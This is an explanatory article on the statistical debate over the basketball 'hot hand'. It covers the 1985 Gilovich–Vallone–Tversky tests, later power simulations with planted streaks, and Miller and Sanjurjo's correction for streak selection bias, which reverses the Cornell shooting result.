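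Free throws avoid this problem because players take them from a fixed distance with nobody defending. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky examined pairs of free throws by nine Boston Celtics players over two seasons and found no evidence that the second shot depended on the first. Wardrop's tables give the counts for all 2,049 pairs. Four players shot better after a hit and five after a miss, but no player's difference was significant on a two-sided test.

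Those tables also allow a combined estimate that compares each player only with himself. If the second shot did not depend on the first, the nine players would have made both shots about 1,154 times. They did so 1,162 times, which corresponds to an advantage of about 2 percentage points after a hit, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 6. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains plausible. Because these free throws come in pairs, they provide no data on what happens after three hits in a row.

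For the third data set, 26 members of Cornell's men's and women's varsity teams took up to 100 shots each in a controlled experiment. Their average hit rate was 49% after three hits and 45% after three misses. One player was significantly streaky, which Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky attributed to chance because 26 tests at the 5% level should produce about one false positive. Later researchers challenged that interpretation.

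The Cornell experiment removed the defenders, but it was much smaller. A player who makes about half of 100 shots takes only ten or so after three straight hits. Across all 26 players, the standard error of the 4-point gap is roughly 4 points, so the confidence interval runs from about −4 to 12. (These figures don't correct for a bias in the hit rates that nobody noticed for 30 years.) The result was consistent with no hot hand, but also with one large enough to matter to a coach. The experiment had too few shots to exclude a modest average gap. The game data had enough, but defence and shot selection might hide a hot hand in games.

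The Cornell players also bet on whether they would make each shot, choosing a larger or smaller stake. They bet more after a hit, but their bets did not predict their success. This suggests that players cannot tell when they are hot, though it is a demanding test. If a player's chance of making a shot is 55% half the time and 45% the other half, and he always senses which it is and bets accordingly, the correlation between his bets and his hits will still be only about 0.1.

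### Three claims with different evidence

The shot data support the limited claim that the tests detected no dependence between one shot and the next. They also show that the fans were wrong about the size of the effect in games. The fans had estimated the player's hit rate for the shots he takes, which already includes any effect of tighter defence or harder shots. Opponents' reactions to a hot player may explain why the 76ers did no better after a hit, but the fans' guesses would still be wrong. *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, finds the evidence on this point convincing.

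The claim that players never have a hot hand is much stronger. It requires tests that would probably have detected one, and data in which nothing else hid it. The Celtics' free throws show how a test designed to find something else can miss a real change in shooting. Wardrop found that the players made 72% of their first shots and 78% of their second. Eight of the nine players improved, and the overall difference was far too large to be chance. Wardrop suggested that the first shot may have served as practice. This isn't a hot hand, because the players improved whether or not the first shot went in. But their chance of scoring was not constant, and a test of whether making the second shot depends on making the first could not reveal that.

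How much the non-significant results should lower someone's confidence in the hot hand also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. Bar-Eli, Avugos and Raab (2006), in *Twenty years of "hot hand" research*, point out that, according to a large body of psychological research on self-efficacy (a person's belief in their own ability), success raises confidence and confidence improves performance. On that theory, a player repeating the same shot under the same conditions should do better after a success. Someone who accepted the theory had reason to ask for strong evidence before giving up their belief in the hot hand.

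A separate experiment supports the claim that people misperceive random sequences. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky showed 100 fans sequences of 21 hits and misses, supposedly from a player's record, and asked whether each was streak shooting, chance shooting or alternating shooting. In one sequence, a hit was as likely to be followed by a miss as by another hit, as with a fair coin. According to Tversky and Gilovich's 1989 account, 65% of the fans called this sequence streak shooting. The sequences the fans chose as the best examples of chance switched between hits and misses 70% or 80% of the time, which is too often for a random process.

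This result does not depend on the power of any test for streaks in real shooting. It fits Tversky and Kahneman's earlier argument that people expect a small sample to resemble its population more closely than it does. The fans expected even 21 shots to show a balanced mixture of hits and misses. But the result is weak evidence about whether the hot hand is real, because fans who see streaks in random sequences may also be watching players who really are streaky.

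Wardrop offered another explanation for the fans' belief, which doesn't require them to misjudge randomness. Larry Bird and Rick Robey both shot slightly better on their second free throw after missing the first. Bird made 88% after a hit and 91% after a miss, while Robey, a much weaker shooter, made 59% and 61%. But if a fan forgets who took which shot and combines the two records, the rate is 81% after a hit and 73% after a miss, because Bird made most of the first-shot hits and Robey had most of the misses. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each group reverses when the groups are combined. For all nine Celtics together, the rates were 79% after a hit and 74% after a miss, a significant difference. Wardrop argued that fans cannot remember separate figures for thousands of players, so they may correctly notice the combined pattern but mistake it for a hot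 hand.

### The exchange of 1989

Larkey, Smith and Kadane defended the fans in a 1989 article, "It's Okay to Believe in the Hot Hand". They collected data on 18 leading players in 39 professional games from the 1987–88 season. Their ordinary serial correlations were consistent with the 1985 study. Half were positive, half were negative, and the average was close to zero.

Larkey, Smith and Kadane argued, however, that this was the wrong way to look for a hot hand. As Eldar Shafir summarizes their view in *Preference, Belief, and Similarity* (Tversky and Shafir, 2004), a collection of Tversky's papers, spectators see each player's shots mixed with everyone else's. Five hits spread over a whole game make a different impression from five hits in quick succession with no teammate scoring in between. The researchers therefore looked for clusters of success within short stretches of a game. Vinnie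 Johnson of the Detroit Pistons, already famous as a streak shooter and nicknamed "the Microwave", stood out from the other players, and they concluded that he deserved his reputation.

Tversky and Gilovich replied that this confused two questions, whether the hot hand exists and why people believe in it. They used the same data to test whether the hot hand might be a brief effect that a whole-game correlation would dilute. They kept only pairs of shots by the same player with at most one teammate's shot in between, which were usually less than a minute and a half apart. The correlations averaged −0.02. They were negative for 11 players and positive for 6, and none of the results was significant. Allowing more or fewer intervening shots made little difference.

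Tversky and Gilovich had two further objections to the case for Johnson. Larkey, Smith and Kadane had assumed that a player takes shots at a constant rate, but Johnson shot more often after a hit, so he could score several baskets close together without becoming more accurate. According to Bar-Eli and colleagues, the case also relied heavily on a run of seven hits in a playoff game against the Los Angeles Lakers, but that run existed only because of a coding error. When Tversky and Gilovich corrected the error, Johnson no longer stood out.

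The reply undermined most of the case that Johnson had a hot hand. It was less decisive against brief hot spells in general, because the new test still used shots from games, where defenders can respond to a player who has just scored. The test also split each player's record into smaller pieces, so the lack of significant results for individual players was weaker evidence than the near-zero average.

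Robert Hooke, another early critic, wrote in a 1989 passage quoted by Bar-Eli and colleagues that a little success in almost any competitive activity made him confident and improved his play, and that a few failures had the opposite effect. His experience gives a plausible mechanism for the hot hand, but it could not settle the dispute because the 1985 study had questioned whether players' impressions of their own form were reliable.

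### From "no evidence" to "a cognitive illusion"

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky used the phrase "cognitive illusion" in 1985, and Tversky and Gilovich made it more prominent in two 1989 articles. They used "The Hot Hand as Cognitive Illusion" as a heading in *The cold facts about the "Hot Hand" in basketball*, and they titled their reply to Larkey, Smith and Kadane "The 'Hot Hand': Statistical Reality or Cognitive Illusion?" They opened the reply by remarking that myths die hard.

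They still worded some of their conclusions carefully. They denied that shooting is pure chance like tossing a coin, and said that a player's chance of making a shot was "largely independent" of earlier shots. They also noted that a player may score more in some periods by shooting more. But in the same passage they wrote that a player's shooting percentage is "unaffected by the player's prior performance". They were claiming that the effect is absent, based on tests that had failed to detect it. The experiment on random sequences probably made this step look safer than it was, because it offered an explanation of why so many people would believe in the hot hand even if it did not exist.

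The biologist Stephen Jay Gould went further in 1989, writing that everybody knows about hot hands but that "no such phenomenon exists". He thought that streaks in baseball were also products of chance, except for Joe DiMaggio's run of 56 games with a hit in 1941. The economist Camerer (1989) asked in *Does the Basketball Market Believe in the 'Hot Hand,'?* whether people who bet on basketball shared the fans' belief.

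Teaching materials presented the matter as settled. Macmillan Learning's resource for psychology students, *Hot and Cold Streaks in Basketball and the Stock Market*, uses the hot hand to illustrate how people misinterpret random sequences, and says "statistical facts" conflict with intuition. The same publisher's blog post *Like Sports, Life is Streaky* calls the hot hand a universally shared belief that "just isn't so". The Conversation's *Momentum isn't magic* quotes Kahneman's later judgment that the hot hand is "a massive and widespread cognitive illusion". None of these sources distinguishes the evidence that fans misread random sequences from the weaker evidence that players never get hot.

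Players and fans were harder to persuade. According to Bar-Eli and colleagues, Tversky used to say he had won a thousand arguments on the subject and convinced no one.

Researchers also looked for streaks in other sports, with mixed results. In 1993 Albright examined 501 season records of baseball batters and found that some players were streaky in particular seasons, but only about as many as chance would produce. Stern and Morris objected that Albright's method had almost no power to detect streaks in a single player. In 1995 Gilden and Wilson reported streaks in golf putting, mainly when the difficulty of the putt matched the player's ability. Smith later suggested that their volunteers, who each took 300 putts for very little money, may simply have concentrated more at some times than at others.

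In 2006, Bar-Eli and colleagues counted 13 studies against the hot hand and 11 in favour, and described the supporting evidence as limited and often weak. Such a count gives equal weight to a study that could easily have missed a hot hand and one that would almost certainly have found it. Some statisticians had raised this problem much earlier. In 1990, Kaplan argued that a model of independent shots with a constant chance of success was too simple for a real game. Swartz argued the same year that the 1985 study's tests were not very powerful against some alternatives. He singled out the chi-square test on sets of four shots, which Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had added to answer this objection.

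## Simulated shooters with planted streaks

Nobody could say how often the 1985 tests would miss a real hot hand, because nobody knew which players had one. Simulated players solve this problem. A researcher writes a program that produces hits and misses, decides in advance how streaky the shooting will be, and counts how often the test notices. An effect put into data on purpose like this is a planted effect. (People who audit AI models use the same idea when they first train a known hidden behaviour into a model.)

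Korb and Stillwell (2003) found it odd that the 1985 study did not check its statistical power, since Tversky had criticised psychologists for neglecting power. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2019) lists several researchers who did run such checks. Wardrop (1999) and Miyoshi (2000) simulated players whose next shot depends on their recent ones, while Korb and Stillwell, and later Stone (2012), simulated players whose underlying accuracy changes over time. Some researchers now simulate the power of their own tests. *The Hot Hand and Its Effect on the NBA* (Margolin, Law and Ritov, 2020) does this with professional games.

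### How the method works

1. Choose a model of the hot hand and give it an exact size. For example, a player makes 55% of his shots after a hit and 45% after a miss.
2. Generate many artificial records from the model, each as long as the real one.
3. Run the original test on every artificial record.
4. Count the share of records in which the test rejects the null hypothesis. This is its power against the planted effect.
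5. Set the effect to zero and repeat. The share of rejections is now the false-alarm rate, which should equal the significance level.
6. Repeat with other effect sizes, record lengths and models.

In pseudocode, for a test that compares the hit rate after a hit with the hit rate after a miss:

```
function rejection_rate(effect, shots, repeats):
    rejections = 0
    repeat this many times: repeats
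        record = simulate_player(effect, shots)
        gap = hit_rate_after_hit(record) - hit_rate_after_miss(record)
        shuffled_gaps = the same gap in 1,000 random reorderings of record
        if gap is larger than 95% of shuffled_gaps:
            rejections = rejections + 1
    return rejections / repeats

false_alarms = rejection_rate(effect = 0,    shots = 100, repeats = 2000)
power        = rejection_rate(effect = 0.05, shots = 100, repeats = 2000)
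```

The test in this code is a permutation test. If every shot has the same chance of going in, all orderings of a player's hits and misses are equally likely, so the real ordering has a 5% chance of being among the streakiest 5%.

Simulating a shooter with no planted streaks can reveal a fault in the test. Ritzwoller and Romano simulated 100,000 records of 100 shots by a player with a constant 50% chance of hitting. They applied a one-sided test at the 5% level, with a cut-off taken from a bell curve centred on zero. When the test compared the hit rate after one hit with the hit rate after one miss, it gave a false alarm in 3.9% of records. The figure was 2.0% for streaks of three and 1.0% for streaks of four. These rates are below 5% because of streak selection bias, which lowers the hit rate after a streak of hits in a short record. The 1985 tests of individual players used uncorrected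 cut-offs of this kind, so they were stricter than their significance level implied and had less power. A permutation test avoids the fault because the bias affects the shuffled records too.

Simulation can also be slow. One of Ritzwoller and Romano's simulations covered 26 players at once and many combinations of settings. It would have taken about five and a half years if its parts had run one after another, so they derived a formula that gives nearly the same answers immediately.

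### When each shot depends on the last one

The formula is simplest for a player who makes half his shots overall. His chance is ½ + ε after a hit and ½ − ε after a miss, so the true gap between the two hit rates is 2ε. In a record of n shots, about half follow a hit and half follow a miss. The standard error of the observed gap is therefore

√(0.25/(n/2) + 0.25/(n/2)) = 1/√n

and the true gap is 2ε√n standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the observed gap is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. Writing Φ(x) for the area of a bell curve below x, the power is

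power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − 2ε√n)

If a player's hit rate rises by 5 percentage points after a hit (ε = 0.05) and he takes 100 shots, the true gap is exactly one standard error, and the power is 1 − Φ(0.645), or about 26%. The table gives the power for other cases.

| Rise after a hit (ε) | 100 shots | 300 shots | 900 shots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2.5 points | 13% | 22% | 44% |
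| 5 points | 26% | 53% | 91% |
| 9.5 points (the fans' estimate) | 60% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10 points | 64% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The fans in the 1985 survey expected a 19-point gap, which corresponds to ε = 0.095. Even if a Cornell player had been as streaky as the fans believed, his 100 shots would have had a 40% chance of giving a non-significant result. He would have needed about 170 shots for 80% power, and a player with a 5-point rise would have needed about 620.

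The post *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* has a similar calculation for a hypothetical 1,000 shots with a 5-point gap between the two hit rates. The standard error is about 3 points, so even 1,000 shots are too few to detect the gap reliably. Ritzwoller and Romano's formula gives a power of about 47%.

A more sophisticated test would not help much, because a list of hits and misses contains little information about small changes in a player's chance of a hit. Ritzwoller and Romano prove that, for this kind of dependence and in long records, comparing the two hit rates is as powerful as the best test that treats every such alternative fairly.

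### When the effect begins after a streak

Many people would not call a player hot after one hit. Ritzwoller and Romano also planted effects that begin only after two, three or four consecutive shots with the same result. In the version with three, a 50% shooter's chance of a hit rises by ε after three straight hits, falls by ε after three straight misses, and otherwise stays at 50%.

An effect that appears only after a longer streak is harder to detect because it applies to fewer shots. Each extra shot in the streak halves the number of useful shots, which multiplies the standard error by √2. The table uses an approximation to show how the choice of test interacts with the planted effect, for 100 shots and a 10-point change in the player's chance of a hit.

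| Test compares hit rates after | Effect begins after one shot | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hit and one miss | 64% | 26% | 13% |
| Two hits and two misses | 41% | 41% | 17% |
| Three hits and three misses | 26% | 26% | 26% |

If the effect begins after three hits, the comparison based on the last shot alone will usually miss it, because most hits do not complete a streak of three. But the comparison based on three hits discards most of the record, which lowers its power if the effect begins after one. A researcher who reports that the test had 64% power has therefore assumed something about how a hot hand works as well as how large it is.

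### When the hot state is hidden

In the models so far, making shots causes a player to shoot better. Alternatively, his hits may only be the result of sometimes being in a better state, perhaps because he is concentrating well. A hidden-state model gives him a higher chance of scoring in a hot state than in a normal state, with a small probability of switching between them after each shot. The researcher running the simulation knows the state, but the test uses only the hits and misses.

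In *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, the economists Miller and Sanjurjo (2014) compared several tests on both kinds of model. They included two tests from 1985, the runs test and the comparison of hit rates after three hits and after three misses. They also proposed new measures, one of which is the player's hit rate after three or more straight hits. The table shows the average power of each test at the 5% level.

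| Planted hot hand | Shots | Runs test | Three hits against three misses | Hit rate after three or more hits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance rises by 10–40 points after three hits | 300 | 48% | 57% | 75% |
| The same | 900 | 67% | 80% | 90% |
| Chance rises by 5–15 points with each hit, up to three | 300 | 80% | 61% | 80% |
| Hot spells of 10–20 shots at 90–100% accuracy | 300 | 62% | 64% | 82% |
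| The same | 900 | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Hidden hot state, 30–40 points better | 900 | 60% | 60% | 80% |

No test had adequate power with 100 shots under any model. The hidden state was the hardest to detect. The last row covers only the most favourable settings. When Miller and Sanjurjo also included hot states that were 10 or 20 points better, or that came and went more quickly, every test had an average power below 50%, even with 900 shots.

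These averages mix modest effects with enormous ones, so they are a poor guide to a hot hand of any particular size. The models also somewhat favour the new measure, because none of the simulated players has cold spells. The hit rate after three misses therefore adds noise to the older comparison but no signal. In a model like Ritzwoller and Romano's, where players also get worse after misses, the older test would do relatively better.

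The hidden-state model also shows how well the 1985 study's chi-square test on sets of four shots works. The player in the earlier example shoots at 70% half the time and at 30% the other half, in long spells. A typical 76er's record had about 420 shots, or 105 sets of four. In records of that length, the chi-square test would detect this large swing only a little over half the time. The ordinary comparison of hit rates after a hit and after a miss would detect it nearly nine times out of ten.

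The four-shot test does badly because it groups sets of four hits with sets of three, and sets of no hits with sets of one. This player makes or misses all four shots in 25% of sets, compared with 12.5% for a constant 50% shooter. But sets with exactly one or three hits are about as common for both players, at 49% and 50%, so grouping them with the others hides most of the difference.

A test can also miss streaks because opposite patterns cancel. Sun (2004), in *Detecting the Hot Hand*, simulated 16 professional players whose chance of making a shot was 30 percentage points above their average in a hot state and 30 below it in a cold state. For every ten shots, the program chose at random whether the player would switch states after almost every shot or hardly ever. The runs test rejected the null hypothesis in only 18.7% of the simulated records. The steady stretches had fewer runs than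 expected by chance and the switching stretches had more, so the total often looked normal.

Sun intended the rapid switching to represent players and defenders who react to every shot. But a player who alternates between hot and cold from one shot to the next does not have what fans mean by a hot hand. The simulation reveals a weakness of the runs test, but 18.7% is not a good estimate of the test's power to detect ordinary hot spells.

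Sun also compared the two models with the players' real records and concluded that, starting from even odds, the data favoured the hot hand by 68% to 32% on average. This conclusion is unsound because Sun judged each model by the share of its simulated records in which a player's serial correlation varied over the season at least as much as in the real record. A model with extra variation planted in it will almost always score higher on this measure. For one player, the real variation was smaller than in 98.9% of the constant-chance simulations and 99.99% of the hot hand simulations. His record was therefore far less typical of a streaky player than of a constant one, yet Sun's calculation still slightly favoured the hot hand.

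### Why a large hot hand can leave a small trace

Hidden states are hard to detect partly because a hit is poor evidence that a player is hot. Suppose a player makes 50% of his shots in his normal state and 70% when hot, and that his hot spells last 25 shots on average and his normal spells 100. Most of his hits still come from his normal state, because he is hot only a fifth of the time.

The chance that he is hot for the next shot is about 26% after a hit and 13% after a miss. His hit rate is therefore 55.1% after a hit and 52.7% after a miss, so a 20-point hot hand produces a gap of only 2.4 points. The gap grows to 4.5 points after three straight hits, when the chance that he is hot is 39% and he makes 57.7% of his next shots, compared with 53.2% at other times.

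For hits and misses, the gap after one shot is the same as the serial correlation between neighbouring shots. In a model with two hidden states it equals

correlation = r × f(1 − f)δ² / (p(1 − p))

where δ is the difference in accuracy between the two states, f is the fraction of the time the player is hot, p is his overall hit rate, and r is the correlation between his state on one shot and on the next. Here r is 0.95, and the result is 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2² / (0.54 × 0.46) ≈ 0.024. Even if his state hardly ever changed, so that r was almost 1, the correlation would still be below 0.03. Stone analysed the hot hand as this kind of measurement-error problem in 2012. The player's chance of scoring is what matters, but researchers have to measure it through single shots, which are mostly luck.

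Because δ is squared, a hot hand half as large produces a correlation about a quarter as large. Miller and Sanjurjo's simulations followed this pattern closely. They estimated the hot hand by comparing the hit rate after three or more hits with the rate at other times. Planted hot states that were 40, 30 and 20 points better produced estimates of 17, 9 and 4 points. This dilution did not occur when three straight hits themselves raised the player's chance, because the researcher could then see exactly when the effect was operating.

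Dilution lowers power. For the player with the 20-point hot hand, comparing shots after one hit with shots after one miss would have only about 18% power with 900 shots, and 80% power would take roughly 10,000 shots. Collecting more data makes the estimate of the gap more precise but does not remove the dilution, so even with a million shots the gap would still be 2.4 points.

A narrow confidence interval for the average advantage after one hit therefore doesn't rule out a large hot hand. The Celtics' free throws gave an interval from about −2 to 6 percentage points, but a player who shoots 20 points better when hot can easily have an average advantage within that range.

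Whether to correct for dilution depends on the question. The diluted figure is the right one to compare with the fans' guesses, which were about shots taken after a hit, and the right one for a coach who knows only which shots went in. But the difference between the hidden states could be more useful to a teammate, who might notice other signs, such as the shooter's rhythm.

### The Cornell bets

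Dilution also changes what the bets in the Cornell experiment show. The shooter and an observer each bet on every shot. A high bet won 5 cents on a hit and lost 4 on a miss, while a low bet won 2 or lost 1, so the high bet was better whenever the chance of a hit was above 50%. The observers' bets had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the results, which looked like clear evidence that observers could not recognise a hot player.

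Miller and Sanjurjo tested that reading with an imaginary bettor, Lisa, who always knows whether the shooter, Bob, is hot and has a 55% chance of scoring, or is not and has a 45% chance. If Bob is hot half the time, the correlation between her predictions and his shots is at most the 0.1 mentioned earlier. If he is hot only 13% of the time, the maximum falls to about 0.07, and a simulation of 10,000 shots gave 0.06. For the player with the 20-point hot state, a perfect observer's predictions would have a correlation of only 0.16.

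An observed correlation of 0.04 could therefore come from someone who knows a good deal, but also from someone who knows nothing, since the standard error for a single bettor with 100 shots is about 0.1. Even Lisa, at her best correlation of 0.1, would reach significance in a one-sided test only about 26% of the time.

Combining the bettors gives a clearer answer. According to Ritzwoller and Romano, Miller and Sanjurjo re-analysed the bets in 2017 and found an average correlation of 0.07, significantly different from zero. This is plausible, because with about 2,500 shots in all, the standard error is roughly 0.02. The bettors therefore did better than chance, but this doesn't show that they could sense a hidden state. They were about 8 percentage points more likely to predict a hit after seeing one, and that habit alone would have helped them if the shots really were streaky.

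The bets are weaker evidence of how large a hot hand the players believed in. A high bet shows only that the bettor thought the chance of a hit was above 50%, because someone who expected 51% would have made the same choice as someone who expected 80%.

### Testing many players together

The remedy for short individual records is usually to combine them. In the version of *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy* published a decade later, Miller and Sanjurjo (2024) describe the data behind the original dispute as underpowered for testing individuals. Ritzwoller and Romano extended their formula to a test of the average gap across s players, of whom a fraction ζ are streaky and the rest have a constant chance:

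power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − 2ζε√(ns))

In a simulation of 26 players taking 100 shots each, the streaky players improve by 5 percentage points after a hit. If all 26 are streaky, the test will almost certainly detect it. The power is 82% if half are streaky and about 27% if only a fifth are, which is hardly better than testing one player already known to be streaky. When only a fifth are streaky, the constant players add noise and reduce the average effect to a fifth of its size, so the test would need 25 times as many shots to compensate.

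The Cornell experiment's power therefore depended on the size of the effect and how many players had it. If every player had been as streaky as the fans believed, the combined test would almost always have detected it, but the test had very little power to detect a smaller effect in a few players. A non-significant result is therefore strong evidence against the fans' belief, but only weak evidence against the smaller effect.

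To choose a realistic effect size, Ritzwoller and Romano looked at how much NBA players differ. In the 2018–19 season, the field goal percentages of the middle half of players spanned about 7.6 percentage points. They planted an effect half that size, in which half of the players shoot 3.8 points better after a streak of hits and 3.8 points worse after a streak of misses. They then calculated the power of four shooting experiments. The figures below come from applying their formula to the total number of shots in each experiment.

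| Experiment | Players | Shots | Effect begins after one shot | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cornell, 1985 | 26 | 2,515 | 60% | 24% |
| Jagacinski and colleagues, 1979 | 6 | 3,240 | 70% | 29% |
| NBA three-point contest | 34 | about 5,640 | 89% | 41% |
| Miller and Sanjurjo's Spanish players | 10 | 8,400 | 97% | 54% |

None of the experiments had adequate power to detect an effect that begins after three shots. Ritzwoller and Romano took this as their main case because both sides of the dispute define a streak that way. If only a quarter of players are streaky, or if the change is 2.4 points, none of the experiments had adequate power to detect even an effect that begins after one shot.

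These tests can still detect a very streaky individual. The Cornell player whose result was significant in 1985 had a gap of about 38 points between his hit rates after a hit and after a miss, after Ritzwoller and Romano corrected for bias. They compare this to switching between the best and the worst shooter in the NBA depending on the last shot. The formula gives 98% power for a gap that large, even with 100 shots. Finding one such player is almost no evidence for or against ordinary hot hands in the others.

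Ritzwoller and Romano conclude that the experiments cannot show that streakiness in shooting is either small or large. They regard their benchmark as generous, because it assumes that half of all players are streaky and that a player's form varies about as much as ability varies between players. This is open to dispute. Season averages smooth out a player's good and bad spells and also depend on which shots he takes, so they may be a poor guide to how much his accuracy changes within an hour. If half of the Cornell players had improved by 10 points after three hits and worsened by 10 after three misses, the experiment would have had about 81% power. Someone who thinks a hot hand of that size is realistic has reason to take the Cornell result more seriously than someone who expects 3.8 points.

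## A bias in counting streaks, and what later shooting data show

The Cornell experiment was small, and its measure of the hot hand was also biased. A group of shooters whose chance of scoring never changed would have seemed to shoot worse after three hits than after three misses. Miller and Sanjurjo proved this 30 years later in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018). Once they removed the bias, the same shots gave evidence for a hot hand. Researchers still disagree about how strong that evidence is, and they have since looked for the hot hand in much larger sets of shots.

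### Three flips of a coin

Suppose a researcher flips a fair coin three times. Each time it lands heads, she records the next flip. She then works out what share of the recorded flips were heads. Most people expect this share to be one half on average. The table lists the eight equally likely sequences.

| Sequence | Flips written down | Share of heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
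| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | ½ |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Two sequences give her nothing to write down. The average share over the other six is

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + ½ + 1)/6 = 5/12 ≈ 42%

The coin is still fair. Four of the eight flips recorded in the table are heads, so pooling them gives exactly one half. The average across sequences is lower because each sequence counts equally, however many flips it supplies. HHH supplies two heads but counts as a single 1, while THT, HTT and HTH supply one tail each and each count as a 0.

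The same thing happens in longer records. When a flip the researcher has written down lands heads, the researcher also writes down the next flip, so each flip counts for less in that record's share of heads. A tail doesn't add another flip, so heads tend to carry less weight than tails. This is called streak selection bias, and it also affects basketball shooting data if the researcher calculates a hit rate for each player and then averages those rates.

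Miller and Sanjurjo turn the bias into a bet that looks fair. A ticket costs $5. The seller flips a coin four times and records every flip that follows a head. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of the recorded flips are heads, and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or if no flips are recorded, the seller starts again. Of the 16 possible sequences, four win, six lose and six lead to a new round, so the ticket is worth only $4.

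### How large the bias is

The bias has a simple formula when the streak is a single hit. If a player makes m of n shots in random order, his expected hit rate after a hit is (m − 1)/(n − 1), because the other n − 1 shots include only m − 1 hits. A player who makes 50 of 100 shots should make 49/99 of his shots after a hit, or 49.5%, and 50/99 after a miss, or 50.5%. The expected rate is 1/(n − 1) lower after a hit than after a miss, which is about 1 percentage point for 100 shots.

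The bias is much larger for longer streaks, partly because streaks overlap. A player who makes four shots in a row has completed two streaks of three. A hit right after a streak therefore completes another one, but after a miss the player needs at least three more shots to complete a streak. The table gives the expected gap for a player who always has a 50% chance of scoring. The figure for 25 shots and streaks of three comes from *Is it a Fallacy to Believe in the Hot Hand* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2015).

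| Shots in the record | After one hit or one miss | After three hits or three misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | −4 points | −26 points |
| 40 | −3 points | −20 points |
| 100 | −1 point | −8 points |

The gap between the two hit rates is biased by about twice as much as either rate, because the rate after hits comes out too low and the rate after misses too high. With 100 shots and streaks of five, the expected hit rate after a streak of hits is only 35%. The bias shrinks toward zero as the record gets longer.

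### The corrected Cornell result

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky tested whether the average difference between players' hit rates after three straight hits and after three straight misses was zero. Among the 25 players who took shots after both kinds of streak, the hit rate averaged 3 percentage points higher after hits. This was not significantly different from zero, but zero was the wrong comparison, because players whose chance of hitting never changed would have averaged about −9 points.

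Miller and Sanjurjo calculated the expected gap for each player from that player's hit rate and number of shots, and subtracted it from the observed gap. The average gap rose to 13 points, with a standard error of 4.7, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 22. After the correction, 19 of the 25 players shot better after hits than after misses. Five had significant results, compared with about one expected by chance.

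A permutation test gives a similar result without an explicit correction. The result depends somewhat on streak length. The corrected gap is 5.4 points after two shots, which is significant, and 10 points after four, which is not quite significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.07).

For scale, Miller and Sanjurjo note that the best three-point shooter in the NBA in 2015–16 was 12 percentage points better than the median one. They think 13 points is an underestimate, because three hits in a row are only a noisy sign that a player is hot. On Andrew Gelman's blog, which had covered the dispute for years, *hey guess what there really is a hot hand* (2015) called the new evidence "big news".

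### Why this fault differs from low power

The Cornell experiment had two faults that need different remedies. It was underpowered, so its estimates scattered widely, and it was biased, so they centered on the wrong value.

Suppose the players' true average gap is 9 points and the bias lowers the estimate by 9 points. The uncorrected estimate is then centred on zero. With a standard error of 4.7 points, a one-sided test at the 5% level would find a significant effect in 5% of experiments, the same rate as an unbiased test when there is no effect. Removing the bias raises the power to about 61%, which is still too low, but only because of noise.

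Testing 100 times as many players, with 100 shots each, would cut the standard error to about half a point. This would give the corrected test enough power, but it would make the uncorrected test more misleading, because its narrow confidence interval would still be centred on zero and would seem to rule out the 9-point gap that the players really have. To reduce the bias, the researcher needs more shots from each player or a different method of analysis.

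The correction makes little difference to the 1985 study's other main data. The nine 76ers took about 420 shots each, so the bias in the difference between their hit rates after a hit and after a miss was only about a quarter of a percentage point. That is too small to explain why they shot slightly worse after a hit, though defence and shot selection might.

### Shooter 109

Ritzwoller and Romano re-analysed the Cornell shots with permutation tests. For streaks of one to four shots, they compared the hit rate after hits with the player's overall rate and, separately, with the rate after misses. The table gives the p-values for all 26 players together.

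| Streak length | Against overall hit rate | Against hit rate after misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.155 | 0.146 |
| Two | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| Three | 0.042 | 0.004 |
| Four | 0.303 | 0.072 |

They also tested each player separately, with a stricter threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 26 tests at 5%. Only one player, labeled "Shooter 109" in the data set, passed it consistently. He missed his first nine shots, and soon afterwards made 16 out of 17. He then missed 15 out of 18 before making 16 in a row.

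This is the player whose significant result the 1985 study attributed to chance. His p-value was 0.0001. If all 26 players were steady shooters, the chance that any of them would have a p-value that low is about 0.3%, whereas one p-value just under 0.05 would be unremarkable. His result is strong evidence that some players are streaky some of the time.

When Ritzwoller and Romano removed Shooter 109, only one of the eight combined tests remained significant at the 5% level. That test compared shots after three hits with shots after three misses. They conclude that the evidence against randomness in this experiment is limited to Shooter 109.

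The p-values support a weaker conclusion. In Miller and Sanjurjo's figures for individual players, his corrected gap is 56 points. Excluding him lowers the average gap from 13 points to about 11 for the other 24 players, which is still large. The evidence became weaker mainly because the experiment was small, and non-significant results for the remaining players are not evidence that they were steady. Ritzwoller and Romano themselves argue that the experiment had too little power to detect realistic streakiness.

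On the other hand, anyone who relies on the one test that survived has to explain why they prefer it to the seven that did not. Miller and Sanjurjo have a reason for choosing streaks of three, since psychological research suggests that people start to see a streak at the third success. But the Cornell data alone do not settle whether ordinary players have a hot hand.

### Other shooting experiments

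Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the results of several other experiments in the same way. Avugos and colleagues had repeated the Cornell study with Olympic players in 2013 and found no hot hand. In 1979, Jagacinski and colleagues had recorded six former college players taking 60 shots in each of nine sessions, but hot-hand researchers had overlooked the data. Miller and Sanjurjo also ran their own experiment with semi-professional players in Spain, most of whom took 300 shots in each of three sessions.

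| Experiment | Shots per player | Corrected gap after three shots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olympic players | 40 | +18 points |
| Cornell players | usually 100 | +13 points |
| Former college players | 540 | +7 points |
| Spanish semi-professionals | 900 or more | +4 points |

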